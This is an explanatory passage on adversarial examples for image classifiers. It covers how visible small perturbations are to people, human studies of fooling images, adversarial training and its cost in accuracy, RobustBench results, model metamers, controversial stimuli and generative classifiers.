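Suppose a perturbation of one brightness step falls on an area of mid-grey, where every pixel has the value 128. Neighbouring pixels can then have values of 127 and 129. The light from a screen isn't proportional to these values. *Feasibility of a Web-Based Survey of Hallucinations and Assessment of Visual Function*, which describes a letter test that people take on their own computers, assumes that it grows with the square of the value. The two pixels then give off light in the ratio of 16,129 to 16,641, and the contrast is 512/32,770, or 1.6%. The same calculation for other greys and for two steps gives:

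| Original pixel value | One step up and down | Two steps up and down |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (dark) | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 128 (mid-grey) | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 250 (nearly white) | 0.8% | 1.6% |

A person with normal vision scores 1.95 on the letter test. The score is the base-10 logarithm of contrast sensitivity, so the contrast threshold is 10^−1.95, or about 1.1%. Going by this figure alone, people should be able to see a one-step change on mid-grey, and a two-step change easily.

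People usually can't see a perturbation, because it is much harder to see than a letter. The test assumes a screen with 44 pixels per centimetre, viewed from 56 centimetres, which puts about 43 pixels in one degree. A letter is about 21 pixels across. Static can change from one pixel to the next, so it can complete a cycle every two pixels, or about 21 cycles per degree. That is more than eight times as fine as the stripes people see best. The letters also stand on a plain background, whereas a photograph contains detail that masks faint patterns. Ashraf and colleagues note that contrast sensitivity describes simple patterns on uniform backgrounds, and that predictions for complex pictures must also account for masking.

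A classifier has no such threshold. Its weighted sums include the full difference between pixel values of 127 and 129, however fine the pattern is and whatever surrounds it.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether each of 50 bird images was perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each in its original form and with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps. People did poorly at one and two steps, but identified most of the changed images at four steps and over 80% at eight. A ResNet50 with ordinary training labelled 73.7% of unchanged bird photographs correctly, but only 0.15% after an attack limited to one step. A change that people mostly overlook therefore made the network almost always wrong. The two tasks differ, though, because the participants had to notice a change and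 the network had to name a species of bird.

The detection rate at eight steps is about three times the 27.4% in the study of images altered to fool vision-language models. The instructions and the choice of images probably explain much of the gap. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples of perturbed images beforehand, and each bird appeared in five versions, which made comparison easier. Four fifths of the images were perturbed, so people may also have been inclined to answer "perturbed". This inclination can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the detection rate at one step just as much.

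Other studies confirm that visibility depends on the picture and the attack. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), people did no better than guessing (50%) on faces changed by up to 12 steps with either of two attack methods, and reached only about 60% at 16 steps. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared originals and perturbed copies side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 steps and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. A casual viewer may thus miss a change of 8/255 that someone who knows what to look for may notice.

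### Gaze, grouping and repeated passes

The eye sees fine detail only near the centre of gaze. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) puts the sharp region at about the central five degrees of the visual field, with resolution falling steadily beyond it. The study's test pictures were 14.2 degrees wide, so a circle five degrees across covers about a tenth of the picture. If a change is visible only at full sharpness, a person cannot see it while it lies outside that region. People compensate by moving their eyes, so they can inspect any part of a picture closely, but not all of it at once.

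Vision also joins short pieces of edge into contours, and contours into whole shapes. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people recognise objects mainly by shape and by the relations between parts, and that models of human vision should do the same. Small changes scattered over thousands of pixels don't move the outline of a cat, so they hardly affect recognition by shape.

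Most of the classifiers in these experiments process an image in a single pass from pixels to label. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the visual cortex has far more connections leading back to earlier stages than leading forward. The brain can therefore use a first impression of an object to reprocess the details. Reprocessing takes time, so human vision should behave more like a single-pass network when people see an image only very briefly.

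### Where the contrast with a classifier is too simple

Classifiers discard visual information, as people do. A 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million numbers, but a classifier that takes images of 224 × 224 pixels receives only 150,528, or about 0.4% as many. Resizing destroys detail that a person could see by looking closely. The network then discards more; a BagNet, for example, discards the arrangement of the whole object. The classifier still receives the resized image exactly, and it keeps some faint patterns that people lose.

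The brain does not filter out every faint perturbation at the start of visual processing. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), 50 people tried to detect small perturbations designed to affect recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition. They were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper's conclusion, stated in its title, implies that the neurons are susceptible too. If neurons there respond to changes that people can't detect, the stability of human recognition must come partly from how the brain combines signals from many neurons. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also cites a brain-scanning study in which the early visual cortex responded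 differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise.

Giving a network an eye-like input helps only a little. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that networks with retina-like sampling resisted small perturbations better than the comparison networks. But the large perturbations that fooled them looked no more meaningful to people than those that fooled a network with coarser sampling. The eye's limits may explain why people miss some changes, but they don't explain why people use different features from classifiers when everything is visible. Dujmović and colleagues make this point with attacks that alter an object's colours or pose, since people plainly see these changes and still recognise the object.

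### A glimpse of a cat or a dog

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for networks also affect people who see an image only briefly. They used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They computed each perturbation to push ten convolutional networks at once towards the other class in the pair, for example towards classifying a cat as a dog. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the picture outside its centre, as the eye does. The perturbation could change each pixel by at most 32 brightness steps, which is visible on a screen but doesn't hide what the object is.

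The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of a high-contrast pattern to stop further processing. They pressed one of two buttons to say which class they had seen. Some pictures were clean, some had the perturbation, and some had the same perturbation turned upside down. Turning it upside down keeps its strength and texture, but it no longer lines up with the object. The upside-down version changed fewer than 1.5% of the labels given by two networks that were not used to make the perturbations.

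The table shows how many people were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on each kind of control. Not everyone took part in all three comparisons. If perturbations had no effect, about half the people in each comparison should be less accurate on the perturbed pictures.

| Classes | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
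| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Elsayed's, republished these data and reported that people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the perturbation than with its flipped version.

A perturbation could lower people's accuracy simply by degrading the picture. To test for this, Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs of something else, such as an airplane, altered by 40 steps towards "dog" or "cat", and made them choose between those two answers. If the perturbation only added noise, people would choose each answer 50% of the time. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the class that the perturbation aimed at significantly more often. This bias was clear in fast answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

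The perturbations may still have worked partly by covering up parts of the object. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. Participants got 13.5% of the perturbed pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the flipped controls, so some of the effect did not depend on brief viewing. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations broke up or strengthened edges, altered textures and made use of dark areas. The same change in pixel value produces more contrast in a dark area, as in the calculation for a pixel value of 50.

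### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out how a classifier labelled an image. They told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers to pictures, then asked them to guess its answers. In one version they asked "What is this?" instead. The images stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Most tests used fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues, but others used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

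Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed. The table shows both figures.

| Images | Choice | Participants | Share of people above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
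| 48 fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 fooling patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 fooling patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static images | Pick the image that fits a label | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | Nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
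| 22 photographs with a noise patch | Machine's label or a random one | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 textured 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap between the two measures is widest for the tests with 48 labels. Someone who guesses at random on 48 images can expect one match, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this method. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels chose the classifier's label for at least half of the images.

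Both measures still show more agreement than guessing would produce. Zhou and Firestone point out that in the first test with 48 labels, the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. But Dujmović and colleagues found that the machine's label ranked ninth on average, and that people most often chose a different label for three quarters of the images. A few images account for much of the agreement, such as a pattern labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like one.

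The results for static are the most surprising, because these images seem to have no structure. Zhou and Firestone mention that a close look can reveal a small object, often near the centre. Participants also saw five photographs of the target class for comparison, and they improved with practice. The search that produced the static apparently left something in it that people can find.

Zhou and Firestone did not test the panda photograph, and they doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even with only two labels to choose from. They attribute this to the limits of the eye, and argue that such images are therefore weak evidence of whether people and networks recognise objects in similar ways. They conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance between an adversarial image and the classifier's label if the changes are visible, still work from a different viewpoint and fool several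 networks, and if the classifier is about as accurate as people.

### Harder choices and other images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or simple shape. One fooling pattern contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". If the other labels are "bagel" and "computer keyboard", the curve suggests "volcano". If they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the curve does not help much, because all of these can have one too.

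The study consisted of five online experiments, each with 200 people. In the first, people saw ten fooling patterns and chose among four labels for each. When the alternatives to the network's label were picked at random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared a visible feature with the image, they agreed 28.5% of the time, only slightly above the 25% expected by chance. The network was more than 99% confident in its label even with all 1,000 labels available, including the similar ones.

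Choosing the alternatives by hand makes the test deliberately hard. Zhou and Firestone had used a less subjective method, offering the network's second choice as the alternative, and people still preferred its first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues object that when a network gives 99% to one label, its second choice may not be the alternative that people find most tempting. Both results fit the idea that people recognise some features of the network's label but can't tell it from everything else with those features.

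The other four experiments varied the images:

- In the second, the researchers replaced fooling patterns with others that the network gave the same label just as confidently. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most lifelike patterns, and below chance on the least lifelike ones.
- In the third, people chose from ten labels. They agreed with the network on about 26% of patterns made to fool ImageNet networks, but were close to the chance level of 10% on those made to fool digit classifiers. On digit patterns that had evolved pixel by pixel, they were at chance.
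- In the fourth, the researchers made new static by following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was over 99% confident. People had to pick the right one of three images and did no better than chance. Not one image did significantly better than guessing.
- The fifth used 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. With random alternatives, people agreed with the networks well above chance, but with similar alternatives they fell slightly below it.

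The fourth experiment limits what we can conclude from Zhou and Firestone's static. Static evolved over thousands of rounds may contain a small visible object, but static made with the gradient apparently doesn't need one. The fifth experiment bears on Zhou and Firestone's conjecture because its patterns are visible and fool many networks. People saw some resemblance, but it wasn't specific enough for them to pick out the networks' label.

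Dujmović and colleagues also reject limited eyesight as the main explanation. The same search algorithm produced some images that people could match to the label and some that they couldn't, and the network seems unlikely to have used invisible detail only in the second kind. This is a good argument about fooling patterns, but it doesn't apply to the panda, where the change is close to the limit of what the eye can resolve.

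### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. The object in a photograph ordinarily determines what people answer and hides the effect of a faint perturbation. The researchers therefore showed two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, so that the object could not favour either one, and asked which copy looked more like a cat, for example. The copies stayed on the screen until the participant chose.

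Guessing gives 50% in each of these experiments. The last column gives the range that probably contains the true average over all four budgets.

| Photograph | The two copies | Participants | Choices that matched the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | More cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object | Altered towards "cat", and with the same alteration mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
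| Another object | Altered towards "cat" and towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% |

In the first experiment, a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored copies in the second experiment are changed just as strongly but might look less distorted. The third experiment is the most convincing because people gave different answers about the same two pictures depending on whether the question was about, for example, cats or trucks, which a difference in picture quality can't explain. Its weakness is that the question can seem senseless, as when people have to say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

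The effect grew with the perturbation budget, but it was measurable even at two steps. At two steps in the third experiment, people agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations agreed on 85.3%. Inattention pulls people's agreement rate towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues think it explains only a small part of the difference.

The researchers computed these perturbations against six networks at once and made sure they would still work when rotated, shifted or rescaled, partly because participants used different screens. A perturbation that exploits the quirks of a single network would probably influence people less. Elsayed and colleagues had expected the blurring layer that imitates the eye to matter more, but Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable benefit from it.

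In another experiment, researchers altered each photograph towards the same class twice, once with convolutional networks and once with vision transformers, using a budget of 16 steps. The 396 participants chose the transformers' version as the better likeness 60 to 63% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, often along the edges of the original picture, and people tended to prefer the copy with more edges. The correlation was weak (0.16), but it fits the role of contours in human vision. The influence on people's choices may therefore come from slight changes to visible shapes as much as from patterns that people could never notice.

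### Guessing, seeing and being fooled

The percentages in these studies are hard to compare because chance ranges from 2% to 50%. A simple correction treats people as if they either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options. If a is the share of answers that match the classifier and c is the chance level, the share of known answers is

(a − c) / (1 − c).

| Test | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for guessing |
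|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, fooling patterns, two labels | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Zhou and Firestone, fooling patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, four labels, random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, four labels, similar alternatives | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, two brightness steps | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| The same test on a separate network | 85.3% | 50% | 71% |

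The corrected figures for fooling patterns range from 5% to 48%. They should be about equal if people knew some of the labels and guessed the rest, so people must be using partial clues, which help more or less depending on the other labels. People could have reached the 10% agreement they did without recognising any object, by using colour to narrow 48 labels down to ten and then guessing.

People can guess a classifier's label for an image without seeing the labeled object in it. Zhou and Firestone accept this, and compare it to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. They add that a classifier can't make this distinction because it has to choose a label from its list, so "bagel" may also mean only that the image looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list. But the classifier also reports 99% confidence, even when the list includes labels that people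 find equally fitting, so a few features that people take only as a hint are conclusive for the classifier.

A small bias is also different from being fooled. The 52% in the last experiment is an average over many people and pictures, and a person who followed the perturbation on 52 out of 100 trials would not notice any influence. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps. These studies came closest to fooling people with flashed pictures and changes of 32 steps, which added fewer than ten errors per hundred pictures. None of the four studies tested people on a change as small as the one that switched the classifier's label from panda to gibbon.

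The small effects still count against the idea that perturbations are meaningless noise to people. Noise can make a cat harder to recognise, but it should not make an omelette look more like a cat than like a truck. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This agrees with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that perturbations carry information about the label, at least when they transfer between networks. People apparently pick up a little of that information but give it much less weight than the object in the image.

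Veerabadran and colleagues cite research in which networks with more training data matched or exceeded people on some kinds of image noise, yet still made systematically different mistakes. Dujmović and colleagues found that when people and networks labelled fooling patterns and the alternatives were similar, two people were more likely to choose the same label than a person and a network were. People therefore shared an interpretation of the patterns that differed from the networks' interpretation.

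## Training classifiers to rely on what people see

People give the object in a photograph far more weight than any faint pattern. Adversarial training pushes a classifier to do the same. Classifiers trained this way withstand small changes to an image much better than ordinary ones, and some experiments suggest that they also respond to images more like people do. But people and robust classifiers still disagree about many images that researchers have computed to show their differences.

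### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted change to it can cause. The training program then looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where E is the average over images x and their labels y, L is the loss, and the maximum covers every change δ within the perturbation budget. Finding the maximum means attacking the current network. Minimising the average means training the network to withstand that attack.

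One training step has four parts:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled photographs.
2. It holds the weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find a change to each photograph, within the budget, that makes the loss for the correct label as high as possible.
3. It holds the altered photographs fixed and computes the slope of the loss for each weight, using the original labels.
4. It moves every weight a small step against its slope and goes on to the next batch.

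The program has to search again for every batch, because a change that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. Earlier versions of adversarial training searched with a single gradient step, which had serious shortcomings.

If the worst-case loss on an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the classifier gives the correct label more than half of the probability after every permitted change, so no permitted change can fool it on that image. This guarantee depends on finding the worst change, which the search may miss in practice.

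Under the strongest attacks the researchers tried, their MNIST network correctly labelled more than 89% of the digits, and their CIFAR-10 network 46% of the pictures. They also found that a network needs to be much larger to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images. To withstand attacks, the boundary it draws between classes has to keep each image and all the slightly altered versions of it on the correct side, so that boundary can be far more complicated than one that only separates the original images.

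### Why a faint cue loses its weight

The earlier example with one visible and one faint cue shows how this kind of training discourages non-robust features. For the label +1, the visible cue is typically 1 and the faint cue is typically 0.02. The best ordinary classifier gives them weights of 4 and 800, so a typical score is 4 × 1 + 800 × 0.02 = 20.

Suppose an attacker can change each cue by up to 0.04. Lowering both by that amount makes the visible cue 0.96 and the faint cue −0.02, and the score becomes 3.84 − 16 = −12.16. The classifier now gives almost all the probability to the wrong label. The slope of the loss for each weight is then close to minus the value of its cue, or about −0.96 for the visible cue and +0.02 for the faint one. A training step moves each weight against its slope, so it raises the weight of the visible cue and lowers the weight of the faint one. A step on the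 unaltered example would have raised both weights.

A cue with an average value of μ and a positive weight w contributes w(μ − ε) to the score after the attacker lowers the cue by ε. For the faint cue, μ − ε is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02, so any positive weight lowers the score. A negative weight of the same size lowers it more, because the attacker then raises the cue to 0.06. The best weight for the faint cue is therefore zero, so the classifier has to rely on the visible cue alone.

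Relying only on the visible cue makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The cue has a standard deviation of 0.5 and its mean is two standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses only this cue is wrong about 2.3% of the time. With both cues, the error rate is about 4 in a million.

The calculation also shows that under adversarial training, a cue that survives the permitted change keeps its weight even if people would not use it to name the object, as with the leopard print on a sofa. A deep network computes its own features instead of being given them, so training may alter a fragile feature rather than drop it.

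### The cost in computing and accuracy

Each step of the search requires a forward and backward run through the network, which takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With three search steps, adversarial training therefore takes roughly four times as much computing as ordinary training. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that starting with a period of ordinary training, which needs no search, reduces the computing by 8% to 25%.

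*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy figures for four robust ImageNet classifiers. All four were trained with a three-step search, and the budget was 4/255 in both training and testing.

| Classifier | Weights (millions) | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
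| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Under attack, even Swin-L, the best of the four, mislabels about a fifth of the images it would otherwise label correctly. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and 0% under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 scored 62.6% on unaltered images, a loss of 14 points, and 29.2% under attack, a gain of 29.

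The attack in these tests is AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods that researchers run together. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it to test every entry in the same way. Its founders wanted to separate defences that work from those that only seem to work because their inventors tested them with attacks that were too weak. In late 2020, three published defences on its CIFAR-10 list scored below 0.3% under AutoAttack, although they labelled at least 89% of ordinary pictures correctly. The 2017 network scored 44%, close to the 46% in its makers' own tests. According to the benchmark's paper, *RobustBench*, a large comparison found that AutoAttack gave lower scores than the original publications had in almost every case.

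*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust classifiers on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The table lists the most robust entry in each category. The last column shows how much accuracy on ordinary images all the robust classifiers in that category lose, on average, compared with their ordinary counterparts.

| Images and budget | Leader, ordinary images | Leader, under attack | Average loss, all entries |
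|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that removes small variations of features around their averages in an adversarially trained network. The newest entries on the leaderboard also date from 2024, so these records have stood for about two years.

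The ImageNet record of 62.1% accuracy under attack is uncertain. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* reports 58.9% for the same classifier. According to *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse had 59.6% on the leaderboard, while Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for what appears to be the same network. They used a sample of 1,000 images, so their figure has a margin of error of about three points either way, which could explain the difference. The best robust classifiers therefore label roughly 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack, but their ranking is uncertain.

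The loss on ordinary images is also an estimate. For about half of the entries, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design and used a similar one instead. Every ImageNet design had a match, but the ordinary networks in that comparison were trained with older methods. Comparing against networks trained with newer methods would presumably make the loss look larger. Robust classifiers' average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs has nevertheless risen, from 62.6% for entries published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, partly because researchers moved to larger and newer designs. The best ordinary classifier reaches 91.0%.

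### Changing what people report seeing

An attack on a robust classifier has to change features that survive small perturbations. If these are the features that people use, the attack should change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), with photographs from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, birds and crabs. They altered each photograph to mislead either an ordinary ResNet50 or one of three adversarially trained with different budgets. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine groups.

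The largest changes had an L2 length of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. These changes are much larger than those in a typical adversarial example, but people can still recognise an animal after random changes of this length.

Changes computed with the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers either. Changes of the same length computed with a robust network, trained with a budget of 3, led people to choose something other than the original animal in about 90% of their answers. When the researchers aimed the changes at a particular group, people chose that group 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending the photograph with a picture of the target animal had no such effect within the same budget. The robust network's changes even worked on pictures of pure noise, where people chose the target 70% of the time.

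People can see that the content of these pictures has changed, so the pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Attacking a robust network adds things that people recognise, such as parts of another animal, whereas attacks on ordinary networks mostly exploit patterns that people ignore. The earlier experiments with ordinary networks found much weaker effects on people.

The match is only partial. To make as many errors as a second robust network, people needed a change about twice as large. Raising the attack budget used in training from 3 to 10 also made networks less efficient at changing people's answers. People had to choose one of nine animals, so some of the 60% may reflect people choosing the nearest fit to a strange picture.

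### Images that look the same to a network

Classifiers can respond to changes that people ignore, as adversarial examples show, and can also ignore changes that people notice. Adversarial training does not directly address the second problem. People also miss some physical differences, and colour screens rely on this. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, which is physically different. Researchers call such pairs metamers.

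In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They ran a photograph through a network and recorded its activations at one stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the noise produced nearly the same activations at that stage. All later stages depend only on these activations, so the network gives both images the same label. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than the activations of two random photographs match each other.

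If a network discarded only the information that people discard, people would still recognise its metamers as, say, a bear or a chair. Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of ten networks fairly well, but were close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which look like noise. They were close to chance even on late-stage metamers from the five of these networks that were trained on larger image sets than the usual ImageNet one. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

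Certain changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier to recognise, but for every network tested, people recognised metamers from the late layers much less often than the original photographs. A network's resistance to attack did not predict well how recognisable its metamers were, and some changes that improved recognition did not make the networks more robust. Feather and colleagues also found that if other networks could recognise a network's metamers, people usually could too. The metamers that people could not recognise were thus mostly specific to one network, much like the perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer between networks.

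Reznik and colleagues cite this study and the one by Gaziv and colleagues as evidence that adversarially trained networks share something with human vision, but add that such results can arise even when two systems only partly agree. A person may recognise a dog in an image that a robust network helped to create, even though the person and the network would place the boundary between dogs and cats differently.

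### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Researchers can compare classifiers with human perception by finding images on which two classifiers disagree and asking people to decide. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced this test in 2020 and called the images controversial stimuli. According to Reznik and colleagues, the 2020 study used classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made the images by adjusting pixels directly. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the latter. When two robust classifiers disagreed, people often could not recognise anything in the image.

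An image without a recognisable object is a poor test of where one category ends and another begins. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling ImageNet photographs. For a pair of classifiers and two labels A and B, a program adjusted BigGAN's input to minimise

−ln p₁(A) − ln p₂(B),

where p₁(A) is the first classifier's confidence in A and p₂(B) is the second's confidence in B. If both are 90%, the sum is 0.21. If the second falls to 1%, the sum is 4.7. A low sum therefore means that both classifiers are confident and that they contradict each other.

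The researchers used all six pairs of the four classifiers in the table of robust ImageNet networks. They chose eight labels, including lion, race car and container ship, and these form 56 ordered pairs. They kept three images for each combination of classifier pair and ordered label pair, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them. For each image, they chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

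| Prediction of people's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the other participants, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all images (average) | 67.3% |
| One participant and another, on all images (average) | 81.3% |

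The targeted classifiers did no better than guessing (50%) even on images that all ten viewers had labelled alike, so the images were not simply too vague. When people said they were certain of a choice, the classifiers agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority of other viewers agreed more than 92% of the time. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L showed a weak match with people on a measure that takes confidence into account, and the other two classifiers showed no clear match.

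### What the design forces and what it leaves open

This procedure fixes the average score of the four classifiers at 50%, although their individual scores can differ. On each image, one of the two targeted classifiers labels it A and the other labels it B, and the participant has to choose A or B. The scores average 50% because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, and each classifier is targeted in the same number of images.

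A single classifier's score can vary. Suppose one classifier agreed with people 86% of the time, and the other three were equally far from human judgement. Each of those three would score 14% against the first classifier and 50% against each of the other two, for an average of 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with some added variation. That classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

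So the result shows that none of the four classifiers judges these images as people do, but not how much they differ from people overall. Even if all four agreed with people on nearly every photograph, each could still score 50% if a search found images on which it goes wrong. The 17 further classifiers give a better idea of the difference, because nobody chose the images to mislead them. They agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another, though these were images on which other robust classifiers had contradicted each other.

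Among the 17 classifiers, agreement with people had no clear link to resistance to attack, accuracy or size. A moderate link could go undetected in a group this small, and all 17 were near the top of the leaderboard. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a higher rank there means more human-like judgement.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limits of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to keep the same label within a small distance of each training photograph. It doesn't directly guide how the classifier labels images farther away, such as the generated ones, yet people classify most of these consistently. On this view, the classifiers behave as they were trained to, and the findings on metamers and on altered animal pictures don't conflict with the chance result.

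The study has several other limits:

- All of the classifiers had trained for the same kind of robustness, an L∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Training for other kinds might give other results.
- The comparison included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't contradict the 2020 finding that people side with a robust classifier against an ordinary one.
- The researchers used finished networks with different training histories, and only one copy of each, so they can't say which design or training choice matters.
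- Nobody can search for images that target one person's visual system in the same way. Individual people might have peculiar errors too, which would never show up in such a test.

### More data, generative classifiers and language

Training on more images makes classifiers more robust. In late 2020, two CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, with an L2 budget of 0.5, came from the same paper and used the same network design. The one trained with extra images scored 94.7% on ordinary pictures and 80.5% under attack, while the other scored 90.9% and 74.5%. Both figures improved with extra images, so part of the usual trade-off between them comes from a shortage of data. The leaderboard offers little evidence about larger datasets, because 29 of its 30 robust ImageNet classifiers used no extra data. The metamers of networks with larger training sets were still unrecognisable to people, so more images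 alone did not make those networks discard the same information people do.

Another approach changes what the classifier learns. An ordinary classifier learns only which label fits an image best. A generative classifier learns what the images of each label look like, and calculates the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / (the sum of the same product over all labels),

where p(x | y) is how probable the image is among images with label y, and p(y) is how common that label is. Suppose lions and buses are equally common, and a patch of static has a probability of 10⁻⁹ among lion pictures and 10⁻¹² among bus pictures. Bayes' rule still gives "lion" a confidence of 99.9%. But the two small probabilities also reveal that the static resembles neither lions nor buses, which an ordinary classifier never calculates. Hein and colleagues' warning applies here, because some generative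 models rate unfamiliar images as probable.

Generative classifiers have done well in comparisons with people. Golan and colleagues found in 2020 that wholly or partly generative classifiers predicted people's choices on small images better than ordinary ones did. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024) that text-to-image generators, when used as classifiers, relied on shape over texture about as much as people do, were nearly as accurate as people on unfamiliar kinds of images, and made similar errors. The finding about shape is the least convincing, because later critics found that the usual test partly measures how visible the shape and texture are.

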